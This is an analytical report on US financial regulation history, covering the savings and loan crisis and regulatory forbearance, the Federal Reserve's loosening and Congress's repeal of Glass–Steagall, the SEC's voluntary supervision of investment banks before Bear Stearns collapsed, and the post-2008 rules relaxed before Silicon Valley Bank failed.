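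Supervision was already weak. Examiners had learned to check a simple business for compliance with detailed rules, and until 1987 they had no authority to classify loans by how likely borrowers were to repay. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts regularly hired away experienced Bank Board examiners. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued the strongest cases and compromised on the rest. The administration pressed for smaller examination staffs, and California cut its own thrift supervisors from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. When the Board moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, examinations in that district fell by a third and stayed low for two years, just as Texas thrifts were growing fastest.

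### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

Regulators and policymakers had in effect made what the Cleveland Fed's Economic Commentary (1993) called an "interest-rate bet". Their forecast was right, since rates fell sharply and the industry made a profit of $1.9 billion in 1983, but the number of insolvent thrifts kept rising.

| End of year | Thrifts insolvent on tangible capital | Their assets ($bn) | Insurer's reserves ($bn) |
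|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 5.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | −6.3 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

Part of the explanation is that owners of an insolvent thrift have little to lose. Suppose a thrift is $5m short of what it owes depositors and can make a property investment with a 25% chance of gaining $15m and a 75% chance of losing $10m. The investment loses $3.75m on average, so a solvent firm with $10m of capital would turn it down.

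The gamble is attractive to the insolvent thrift's owners. Their shares are worthless if they do nothing, but if they invest and win, they own a thrift with $10m of capital, so the gamble is worth $2.5m to them on average. If they lose, the insurer has to cover a $15m shortfall rather than a $5m one, so the gamble raises the insurer's expected cost from $5m to $11.25m. Insured depositors have no reason to object, and will lend the thrift more money for further bets if it pays a slightly higher rate.

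Real thrifts now had the means to do this. From the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, the industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as commercial banks' assets. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, mainly by selling large certificates of deposit at high rates. It failed in March 1984.

Construction loans suited such firms especially well because they produced reported income at once. A developer who wanted $1m for two years at 12% interest, with a 4% fee, would owe $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The thrift could lend $1.28m and pay itself the extra $280,000 out of the loan. It would report healthy earnings although the developer had paid nothing, and if it kept growing, new loans could hide the losses on old ones.

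Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, called the insolvent institutions "zombies" and blamed both Congress and the insurer for keeping them open. In Texas, even sound banks and thrifts had to pay depositors at least half a percentage point more because insolvent rivals were bidding for the same money. *Real Interest Rates and the Savings and Loan Crisis* (1991) offers preliminary evidence that borrowing by insolvent thrifts helped keep interest rates high across the US economy, though tight monetary policy and government deficits are the more usual explanations.

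Thrifts also lost money for reasons other than deliberate gambling. Most were not fraudulent, and many lacked the skill to judge construction loans. Property prices in the Southwest collapsed along with its oil-dependent economy, and Congress withdrew tax breaks for commercial real estate in 1986. Many commercial banks in the same regions failed despite stricter supervision. Some of the thrifts' later losses would therefore have occurred even if regulators had been firm in 1982.

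### The fight over the insurer's money

The Bank Board began to tighten oversight in 1984. After Empire failed, it limited thrifts' growth, and in January 1985 it restricted direct investments, such as stakes in property projects, to 10% of a thrift's assets unless the thrift got permission for more. The industry, the administration and important members of Congress fought these measures. The Board avoided federal limits on staff and pay by transferring its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks, which were owned by the thrifts they were supposed to supervise.

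Stricter rules were of limited use without the money to close failing thrifts. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in 1987 that the insurer's liabilities exceeded its assets by $3 billion to $7 billion, and that forbearance might have become necessary rather than optional. Thrifts lobbied hard against attempts to refill the insurance fund in 1986 and 1987. Healthy thrifts had reason to resist because the industry would have to repay the money borrowed for the fund, and weak ones had reason to fear that the insurer would use that money to close them.

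The law Congress passed in August 1987 let the insurer raise only about $10.8 billion, and no more than $3.75 billion in any year. This was plainly too little, because 441 thrifts with $113 billion in assets had been insolvent even on their own books at the end of 1986. The law also created a new forbearance programme for thrifts that regulators considered well managed.

The industry also put pressure on regulators in individual cases, most famously that of Lincoln Savings in California. Charles Keating, a property developer, had bought Lincoln for $51 million and moved it into riskier investments. In April 1987 four senators who had received political donations from him met the Board's chairman. A week later they and a fifth senator who had received donations from him met the San Francisco regulators who were examining Lincoln. Those regulators recommended a takeover that spring, but the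 Board moved the case to Washington, and the government did not seize Lincoln until April 1989. The FDIC's *The S&L Crisis* lists Lincoln as one of the costliest thrift failures.

The senators said they were seeking fair treatment for a constituent or a large employer. The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded one of them, Alan Cranston, and criticised the other four less severely. It is hard to tell how much of the two-year delay they caused, because the Board's new chairman, Danny Wall, was playing down the whole industry's problems at the time.

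The order of events suggests that the shock and officials' beliefs started the forbearance, although thrifts welcomed it and lobbied for the 1982 law. Lobbying mattered most later, when the Board wanted to tighten the rules and the industry helped block the money it needed. Officials also had motives of their own. Kane and Yu argue in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost* that lenient accounting protected the reputations and careers of top officials, because the insurer did not have to record losses it was certain to bear.

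### What the delay cost

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut, gives the standard estimate of the final cost. Between 1986 and 1995 the government closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 thrifts that held $519 billion in assets. The total loss was $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers bore $123.8 billion and the industry $29.1 billion.

Some published estimates of the crisis's cost reached $500 billion, often because they included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave that interest out. In the same way, the price of a house is still $100,000 even if a family borrows the full amount at 10% and repays about $316,000 over 30 years.

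Subtracting the $25 billion estimate for early 1983 from the final $153 billion would exaggerate the cost of delay, because the final figure includes thrifts that were still solvent in 1983 and the subtraction ignores the interest the government saved by paying later. At 9% a year, $25 billion in early 1983 would have grown to about $46 billion by early 1990, which is still less than a third of the final figure. The $25 billion rests on a rough assumption that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%, but it would have to be badly wrong for waiting to have been cheap.

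*Capital Forbearance And Thrifts* follows the 996 thrifts that failed to meet capital standards at the end of the 1970s and compares the estimated cost of dealing with them at that time to the actual or expected cost of their later closures. Delay was significantly more expensive, even without counting the harm to healthy competitors. Kane and Yu find that the cost of forbearance also rose on average between 1985 and 1989, but not in every year, so a regulator who looked at one of the better years could have thought that forbearance was working.

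Forbearance also made the problem harder to measure. Brumbaugh (1989) examined 390 thrifts that reported capital of up to 3% of assets at the end of 1988. Excluding goodwill, their capital averaged 0.2% of assets, or about $630 million against $315 billion. In August 1989 the Treasury expected the main clean-up to cost $50 billion. By June 1991 official projections ranged from $100 billion to $160 billion, partly because earlier projections had relied on thrifts' own reports. Those reports were unreliable because examinations were infrequent and accounting rules had been relaxed.

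Withdrawing relief was also expensive. In 1989 Congress phased out the goodwill that regulators had encouraged thrifts to count as capital, and many thrifts fell below the capital requirement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts with them. By July 2000, 141 buyers of failed thrifts had sued. One court awarded Glendale Federal, a thrift, $909 million, but *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (Citron, 2001) reports that an appeals court set the award aside.

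### Forbearance that did less harm

Regulators also let other weak lenders stay open in the same decade, with much less damage. Mutual savings banks had the same mismatch between long-term mortgages and short-term deposits, but their insurer, the FDIC, had enough money to close the worst of them. It gave others net worth certificates while limiting their growth, and it relied less on accounting devices than the thrift regulators did. Some savings banks later failed, but their failures cost a small fraction of what the thrift failures cost.

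Farm and energy banks needed help next. In 1985, 62 agricultural banks failed, more than half of all American bank failures that year, according to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*. In 1986 the three federal bank regulators began to temporarily relax capital requirements for banks hurt by the farm slump, and then for those hurt by the fall in energy prices.

Farm interests complained that the regulators were applying the programme too strictly, and in 1987 Congress ordered a second programme over the objections of all three agencies. The new programme let small agricultural banks spread their loan losses over several years, which critics compared to "cooking the books". But a bank could join only if it had no more than $100 million in assets and adopted a plan to restore its capital. No more than 50 banks took part at any one time, and their assets averaged about $25 million. Together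 they held at most about $1.25 billion, while insolvent thrifts held more than $350 billion. The insurer could have absorbed the loss if all the participating banks had failed.

The bank programmes are therefore poor evidence that the thrifts could have recovered if regulators had given them more time. They do suggest that forbearance is less dangerous when the regulator can still afford to close the firms it is sparing. Without that money, a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close a firm that breaks the terms of its relief.

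### The laws of 1989 and 1991

In August 1989 Congress abolished the Bank Board and its insurer. It created a new thrift regulator within the Treasury and a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, which received an initial $50 billion to close insolvent thrifts. Thrifts now had to meet capital standards at least as strict as those for national banks and could no longer buy junk bonds.

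The 1989 law funded the closures but left regulators much of their discretion over when to act. Commercial banks were also failing in large numbers by then, and many in Congress concluded that supervisors had moved too slowly in both industries. Donald Riegle, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been one of the five senators in the Lincoln affair, was one of the sponsors of early intervention in 1991.

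Congress responded to the crisis with prompt corrective action, part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. It sorts banks and thrifts into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised, and requires the regulator to take harsher steps as an institution's capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law restricts its growth and dividends. If its tangible equity drops to 2% of assets, the regulator must normally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

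Acting when a bank's capital falls to 2%, rather than zero, is meant to catch the bank while its owners still have something to lose. The mandatory steps also protect regulators from political pressure, since an official pressed by a senator can reply that the law leaves no choice. Congress also closed some of the ways around the rule. Undercapitalised banks may not take brokered deposits, which had financed the fastest-growing thrifts. The Federal Reserve becomes liable for some of the insurer's extra losses if it keeps lending to a critically undercapitalised bank for more than five days.

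The insurer must choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, but it still has discretion to choose a more expensive one if the failure would threaten the wider financial system. The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards must each approve this exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must also agree after consulting the president, so several officials are accountable for any rescue.

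The larger weakness is that the triggers depend on measured capital. The thrift with $100m of 6% mortgages was already $24m short at market prices when its books showed capital of nearly 5% of assets. Its reported capital would have taken about seven months to fall to the 2% line. Under the goodwill rules of 1982, a similar thrift might never have reached that line. To reduce this problem, the 1991 law required annual examinations of most institutions and required regulators to account for interest-rate risk in their capital standards. But a lenient regulator could still be slow to make a bank admit its losses, and the automatic steps would then start too late.

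During the 1991 debates, members of Congress were afraid to support anything that a voter might call deregulation. By 1994 the banking crisis was over, and Congress passed a law to reduce what it now saw as excessive burdens on banks.

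## The US separation of commercial and investment banking, 1933–2008

Thrift regulators relaxed their rules in the early 1980s because they could not afford to close hundreds of insolvent firms. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was under no such pressure when it began to loosen the Glass–Steagall Act in 1987. The Act kept banks out of most of the securities business, and by then all five members of the Federal Reserve's Board thought this was at least partly a mistake. They disagreed about whether they could loosen the restrictions without Congress.

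### What Congress separated

Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks trade securities on their own account and underwrite them, which usually means buying a new issue of shares or bonds from a company and reselling it to the public. In the 1920s many American banks did both kinds of business, often through an affiliate (a separate company under the same ownership). Congress ended most of this with four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, commonly called the Glass–Steagall Act.

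Section 16 of the Glass-Steagall Act barred banks from underwriting or dealing in most securities, though they could still trade federal government bonds and the general obligation bonds of states and cities. Section 21 barred securities firms from taking deposits. Section 20 barred banks from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in the securities business, and section 32 limited the sharing of directors, officers and employees between banks and securities firms.

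The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* quotes the stated aim, which was "to prevent the undue diversion of funds into speculative operations". Many in Congress believed that banks had fed the stock market boom with credit and failed when the market collapsed. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reviewed the debates in Congress and found two main worries: that banks would put their own assets into imprudent securities, and that they would have conflicts of interest. A bank might make unsound loans to prop up its securities affiliate, lend to companies in which the affiliate had invested, or advise depositors to buy whatever the affiliate was selling.

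Senator Carter Glass wanted a complete separation but did not get it. In its report, the Senate committee promised to separate banks from their affiliates only "as far as possible". The word "principally" originally appeared in both section 20 and section 21. Senator Robert Bulkley had it removed from section 21 because some large investment houses did so many kinds of business that securities might not count as the principal one, but it remained in section 20. Two years later, Glass supported an amendment to let commercial banks underwrite securities again, but Congress did not adopt it.

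For more than 30 years, banks and securities firms did little to test the barrier between them. According to Santos's *Securities Units of Banking Conglomerates*, they began trying to expand into each other's business in the 1960s, and the barrier gradually weakened.

### "Engaged principally"

In April 1987 the Federal Reserve Board allowed three bank holding companies (companies that own banks), Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust, to underwrite and deal in municipal revenue bonds, mortgage-related securities and commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt. Their banks could not do this themselves, but the holding companies could do it through subsidiaries that already traded government bonds.

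To make this lawful, the Board had to interpret two terms in section 20. First, it decided that "securities" meant only those that banks could not handle themselves. The majority reasoned that it would be odd to forbid an affiliate to do what the bank itself could do. Government bond trading, the subsidiaries' only business, therefore did not count. Second, the Board decided that a firm was "engaged principally" in the forbidden securities if they made up any substantial part of its business. It put the limit somewhere between 5% and 10% of the subsidiary's gross revenue, and started at 5%.

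The second step was strict, since few people would say that a firm is principally engaged in something that brings in a fifth of its revenue. The first step created the opening by allowing a subsidiary that earned $950m a year from government bonds to earn another $50m, or 5% of the $1,000m total, from the newly permitted securities. A bank could also raise the dollar limit by moving more of its government bond trading into the subsidiary.

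Paul Volcker, the Board's chairman, and Governor Wayne Angell voted against. In their dissent, printed in the Federal Reserve Bulletin (1987), they regretted not joining the majority, because they supported the policy and generally agreed with its conditions. But they thought government bonds were plainly securities, so the subsidiaries were wholly, not just principally, engaged in the securities business. They warned that the majority's reading would legally allow banks to affiliate with some of the country's main investment houses, which Congress had meant to prevent, and said the proper remedy was a new law.

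The Board's majority attached many conditions. A subsidiary's affiliates could not buy, for their own account, the new securities it was underwriting until 60 days after the underwriting ended. The bank could not give the subsidiary confidential assessments of customers' creditworthiness, and no advertisement could suggest that the bank was responsible for the subsidiary's obligations. The Board said it might revise these limits as it gained experience.

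The Securities Industry Association sued, as Stigler would have predicted, since it represented the firms that section 20 protected from competition. Congress also imposed a temporary moratorium on such approvals until March 1988. The Second Circuit upheld the Board's reading in February 1988, though it criticised the Board's 120-page opinion for ignoring how the Board had read section 32 in 1936. The court also struck down a further limit that capped a subsidiary's share of the market for each type of security at 5%.

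In 1989 the Board added corporate debt to the list of permitted securities, and *Banks and the Securities Business* gives the revenue limit as 10%. In December 1996 the Federal Reserve (1996) announced a limit of 25%, effective the following March. For the subsidiary with $950m of government bond revenue, the higher limits raised the permitted income from $50m to about $106m and then to about $317m, without any change to the text of section 20.

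The Board justified the 25% limit by citing developments in the securities markets and its experience supervising the subsidiaries. Safe operation is a good reason to want a higher limit, but it is weak evidence of what Congress meant by "principally". Still, 25% is well within the ordinary meaning of the word, and the banks had argued since 1987 that the original cap was too low. The Board's first step, leaving out government bonds, is open to a more serious legal objection than the percentages are.

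### Research on the 1933 rationale

If conflicts of interest had led banks to use their good name to unload bad securities on the public, the issues they underwrote should have performed worse than those of independent investment banks. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, compared similar issues that the two kinds of firm had underwritten before the Act. They found no evidence that banks had fooled investors, and the banks' issues performed better. Investors seem to have known about the conflict and allowed for it, so banks had to offer sound securities to find buyers.

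The result undermines one of the two main reasons for the Act. It does not address the other, which was to protect depositors, because a bank's affiliate could sell good bonds to the public while the bank took too much risk with deposits.

A second paper gave some support to the Board's middle course. In *Organization Structure and Credibility*, Kroszner and Rajan (1995) found that banks could get higher prices for the securities they underwrote by using a separate affiliate instead of an internal department, apparently because buyers trusted the affiliate more. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that regulators' interest in "firewalls" between lending and underwriting might be reasonable, although banks might build them anyway because doing so was profitable.

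Historians also came to doubt that securities affiliates had caused the bank failures of the 1930s. The Cato Institute blames rules against branch banking, which left banks small and fragile, along with crop failures, falling property prices and a Federal Reserve that let the money supply shrink by a third. *The Glass–Steagall Act* (Michel 2016) argues that Congress found very little evidence for its view of the affiliates before it passed the Act. Both sources come from think tanks that favour lighter regulation, but many economic historians would accept most of Cato's list.

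This research cannot have started the loosening, because the Board's first order came seven years before the 1994 paper, but it did strengthen the case for the changes of 1996 and 1999. On conflicts of interest, later evidence supports the Board's stated reason for relief fairly well.

### The Citicorp–Travelers merger and repeal

Congress tried several times to rewrite the Glass-Steagall Act. In May 1995 the House Banking Committee approved a reform bill by 29 votes to 8, a margin England called surprisingly wide in *Banking on Free Markets*, but the bill did not become law. Repeal was hard to pass because banks, securities firms and insurers each wanted different terms. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve Board could raise the percentage of revenue that bank affiliates were allowed to earn from underwriting securities without Congress, and each increase left securities firms with less protection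 to defend.

In April 1998 Citicorp agreed to merge with Travelers, a group that owned insurance companies and the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. This was the kind of affiliation that Volcker and Angell had warned about 11 years earlier. With the cap at 25%, insurance had replaced securities as the main legal obstacle. A separate law, the Bank Holding Company Act, barred the new company from underwriting most insurance but gave it at least two years to sell the forbidden businesses. The Federal Reserve approved the merger that September, and the new company, Citigroup, bet that Congress would change the law before the deadline.

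In November 1999, Congress repealed sections 20 and 32 of the Glass–Steagall Act through the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 8 and the House by 362 to 57. Banks could now affiliate freely with securities firms, but sections 16 and 21 remained, so a bank itself still could not underwrite most securities. A grace period in the earlier law had allowed Citicorp and Travelers to merge before Congress acted. Had Congress done nothing, regulators would eventually have had to make the merged company, one of the largest financial companies in the world, sell much of its business.

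### Whether repeal contributed to the 2008 crisis

Citigroup is the best evidence that repeal did harm. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Wilmarth (2013) attributes its near-failure and government bailout in 2008 to massive losses from risky trading and securitisation (packaging loans into securities for sale). Citicorp could not have owned an investment bank on that scale under the Act as regulators read it before 1987.

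Wilmarth attributes the loosening of the 1990s and 2000s mainly to industry influence. He points to lobbying and donations, regulators who competed to attract large firms, and officials who hoped for jobs in finance or had absorbed its assumptions, much as in Kwak's theory of cultural capture. Robert Rubin, for example, served as Treasury secretary under President Clinton and joined Citigroup in 1999. Such moves show close ties between government and finance, but they can't establish that Rubin or anyone else supported repeal in the hope of a job. Volcker thought the policy sensible even though he voted against it.

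Repeal is hard to blame for the wider crisis because Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the investment banks that collapsed, did not belong to large commercial banks. Section 20 would not have stopped either from building up large holdings of mortgage securities, and Glass–Steagall had never prevented banks from making bad mortgage loans. Wilmarth's own account includes weak federal guidelines on mortgage lending, lenient capital rules and federal preemption of state efforts to stop predatory loans, all of which could have caused harm with section 20 still in force.

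The repeal of section 20 also made the 2008 crisis easier to manage. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns over a weekend, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies. Section 20 would have hindered all of these moves.

Repeal may also have had indirect effects. It allowed larger and more complicated firms, which cost more to rescue, and it may have pushed independent investment banks to take more risk to compete with them. These claims are plausible but very hard to test. Repeal probably made Citigroup's losses worse and had little to do with the collapse of Bear Stearns or Lehman. It also changed less than is often assumed, because the Federal Reserve had already removed much of the barrier before the 1999 vote.

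### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

No American agency supervised the big independent investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities and hold customers' accounts. Each broker-dealer had to keep a minimum amount of net capital, roughly the liquid assets it would have left after paying its debts. When calculating its net capital, it had to deduct part of the value of its holdings in case their prices fell.

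The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let large broker-dealers use their own mathematical models to calculate the deductions from their capital. In return, a broker-dealer's parent company had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group. The SEC expected the deductions to fall "substantially". Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all accepted these terms. Citigroup and JPMorgan also used the new method, but the Federal Reserve continued to supervise their groups.

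The parent companies agreed to send the SEC regular reports on their finances and risks, let its examiners inspect their books, and maintain a system for managing risk across the group. They also had to calculate their capital under the international Basel standards, keep it at 10% or more of risk-weighted assets, and hold enough cash or liquid assets to survive a year without new unsecured borrowing. Each broker-dealer needed at least $500 million of net capital, and had to alert the SEC if its net capital before deductions for market and credit risk fell below $5 billion.

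Besides lower deductions, the proposal offered the firms a home regulator that would supervise the whole group. Without one, European rules could restrict their operations in Europe. The proposal would also let the SEC see trouble in affiliates it had never examined. Most of the 20 comment letters came from the financial industry, and most supported the proposal, though one questioned the use of models that would lower capital.

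The models estimated "value at risk". Suppose a firm used its model to estimate a 1% chance that its portfolio would lose more than $100m over ten trading days. The rule multiplied the $100m by at least three, so the firm deducted at least $300m from its capital. If the firm used data from only a few calm years and estimated $40m instead, the deduction could fall to $120m, although the portfolio was just as dangerous. The multiplier left some room for error, but the firm's own estimate still determined how strict the rule was.

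### What the Inspector General found

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) concluded that Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The firm's liquid assets had risen from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to a high of $21 billion in early March 2008. The requirements assumed that a firm could still borrow against good collateral in a crisis, but Bear Stearns could not find willing lenders.

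SEC staff had known that the firm's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that its leverage was high, and that it was slow to review its mortgage models. They had also known that some of its risk managers lacked expertise in mortgage securities and sat so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. But the staff did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its debt. The Inspector General's expert found no sign that the staff had pressed the firm to raise more capital before March 2008, and thought they had acted as if they had no mandate to do so while the firm met the 10% standard.

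The SEC had also relaxed its own procedures. It approved four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. The rule required outside auditors to review the firms' risk controls, but SEC staff, without proper authority, let the firms' internal auditors do this work. The programme was also small, with a team of three monitoring each firm and an office of seven carrying out inspections.

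The Inspector General did not claim that these failings caused the collapse. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed a sudden loss of confidence in a firm that had adequate capital, and said that the Basel standards did not account for such a run either. A former head of the responsible SEC division blamed too little capital and too few limits on debt. Both explanations could be right, since lenders are quicker to pull their money from a firm with little capital.

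### The claim that leverage jumped from 12 to 33

Bear Stearns's assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of just over 3% in their value would have wiped the capital out. Many accounts of the crisis say that investment banks increased their leverage to this level after the 2004 rule abolished a limit of 12 to 1, but that limit used a different measure and applied to a different company.

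Before 2004, a broker-dealer could choose between two capital tests. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Requiring Daily Computation of Customer and PAB Reserve Requirements* describes both tests, which still exist. Under the basic test, certain debts could not exceed 15 times net capital, and a firm had to warn the SEC at 12 times. Under the alternative test, net capital had to equal at least 2% of certain amounts, mainly money that customers owed the firm. Large firms used the alternative test, which did not limit total assets relative to capital. Both tests applied to the broker-dealer. The figure of 33 described the whole group, for which the SEC had no capital rule before 2004.

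Leverage had also been high before. A 2009 GAO report on four of the five firms found that three had assets of at least 28 times their equity in 1998, a higher ratio than in 2006. The economist Andrew Lo (2012), in *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, used the episode to warn how easily even experts accept a neat story. The Inspector General may have encouraged that story by listing the old 15-to-1 test just before noting that the new programme had no leverage limit.

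Even with this correction, the programme is open to criticism, because the SEC could have used it to limit the whole group's leverage but did not. The Basel ratio was a poor substitute for such a limit. A firm with $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital has leverage of 33 to 1. If the rules treat its assets as a quarter as risky as ordinary loans, its risk-weighted assets are only $82.5 billion and its capital ratio is about 12%, above the 10% standard.

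### Why Cox ended the programme

Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008, the day after the Inspector General's report. By then Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and the other two firms were moving to Federal Reserve supervision. Cox said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the SEC's mandate had been weakened because firms could leave the programme at any time, and Gramm–Leach–Bliley had given no agency the power to make them stay. He had asked Congress that July for authority to set capital standards and to restrict a firm's business as its capital or liquidity fell.

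Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A supervisor who fears that firms will leave may well go easy on them, and voluntary arrangements with frontier AI developers carry the same risk. But none of the five firms left while they were independent investment banks, and European rules gave them a strong reason to stay. The staff failed to press Bear Stearns, perhaps because their mandate was weak, because there were too few of them, or because they trusted the firm's models and the Basel ratio. Under a compulsory programme with the same capital standard, Bear Stearns would still have counted as well capitalised in the week it collapsed.

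## US bank rules after the 2008 crisis

The SEC's programme for investment banks was voluntary. In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act made strict supervision compulsory for every large banking group, but in 2018 Congress relaxed it for many mid-sized ones. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from that relief, collapsed within two days. Regulators proposed tougher capital rules that summer, but by late 2026 they were about to adopt looser ones instead.

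### The $50 billion threshold

Dodd–Frank required the Federal Reserve to set "enhanced prudential standards" for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly), stress tests (estimates of a bank's losses in an imagined crisis), and plans for winding the bank down if it failed.

Mid-sized banks argued that they were paying to comply with rules suited to Wall Street banks. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his did not endanger the financial system. Coffee, who generally favours strict rules, also thought the threshold was probably too low. A fixed threshold catches more banks as prices rise and the economy grows, even if the banks are no larger relative to the industry. Michelle Bowman, the Federal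 Reserve's vice chair for supervision, still makes this argument on behalf of small banks, and called such thresholds "static and outdated" in testimony to the Senate (Bowman, 2026).

In 2018, Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Growth alone could not justify this increase, since a threshold rising 5% a year from 2010 would have reached only about $74 billion. The act's supporters therefore needed Becker's stronger claim, that even banks several times larger than $50 billion posed little danger to the system.

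The 2018 law let the Federal Reserve keep enhanced standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, so the lighter treatment of these banks was partly the regulator's own choice. In October 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and put most banks of this size in the lightest, Category IV. It said it aimed to match the rules more closely to each bank's risk. It had already raised the threshold for its more intensive form of supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018.

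### The duties that Silicon Valley Bank escaped

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life sciences companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. When these companies were raising money easily, they deposited much of it at the bank, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank entered Category IV in June 2021.

After the bank failed, the Federal Reserve compared its duties with those it would have had under the earlier rules:

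| Duty | Under the earlier rules | In March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | Every year from 2020 | First test due in 2024, then every two years |
| Stress test by the bank itself | Twice a year | None |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full ratio | None until late 2023, then a reduced one |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
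| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Reduced the bank's capital | Bank could leave them out |
| Plan for winding down the holding company | From July 2019 | None |

The comparison assumes that Silicon Valley Bank would have grown the same way under stricter rules. Under the old rules, the full liquidity ratio and the treatment of unrealised losses applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure. The bank was too small to meet the first test but had met the second since the spring of 2020. If the old rules had remained in force, it might have avoided them by keeping its foreign business just below $10 billion, as Kane's theory of avoidance would predict.

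Some of the delay came from transition periods, not from the higher threshold. The bank tripled in size in two years, but its first supervisory stress test was not due until more than two years after it reached Category IV. A long transition is reasonable for a bank that grows by a few per cent a year, but it allowed this one to grow rapidly while the strictest duties had yet to take effect.

### Interest-rate losses and the run

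Silicon Valley Bank had the same weakness as the thrifts of 1980, except that it held long-term securities instead of mortgages. It had bought many of them when interest rates were very low, and they lost value as rates rose in 2022.

The bank's managers made this worse. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, the bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded to a breach by changing their assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

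Accounting rules hid most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses. A bank records securities labelled "available for sale" at market value, and those labelled "held to maturity" at roughly what it paid. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had $2.5 billion of unrealised losses on the first group and far more on the second. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports a later finding that the bank's total unrealised losses exceeded its capital. Its official capital ratio was still 12.1%, so it never came near the levels that trigger prompt corrective action.

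On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors and heard the same warnings. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, the day California regulators closed the bank. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008.

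Two days later the government used the 1991 law's exception for threats to the wider financial system to protect all of the bank's depositors, insured or not. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in his letter introducing the review that the failure had systemic consequences "not contemplated" by the 2019 framework (Federal Reserve, 2023). Becker and others had justified the relief on the grounds that such banks did not endanger the financial system, but his own bank did. Most other Category IV banks survived, so the evidence against the 2018 threshold is weaker than the evidence against treating a fast-growing bank with uninsured deposits like any other bank of its size.

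### Whether the full liquidity rule would have caught the bank

The liquidity coverage ratio divides the assets a bank could quickly turn into cash by the net cash it would lose in 30 days of stress under the rule's assumptions. The full rule requires a ratio of at least 100%.

Federal Reserve staff estimated from the bank's own reports that its ratio was below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. It fell to 73% in September, recovered to 91% in December, and was 83% just before the run. To reach 100%, the bank would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February. It would still have passed the reduced version of the ratio, which counts only 70% of the expected outflows, every month, at about 102% or 103%.

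Critics reply that the full ratio would not have looked alarming either. The consultancy FedFin (2023) notes in a summary that it would have stayed out of the high-risk range because of how the rule treats uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve's figures support this criticism. If a shortfall of $14 billion left the bank at 83%, the outflow assumed under the rule was about $80 billion over 30 days. Depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. Even at exactly 100%, the bank would have had enough liquid assets to cover a little over half of that.

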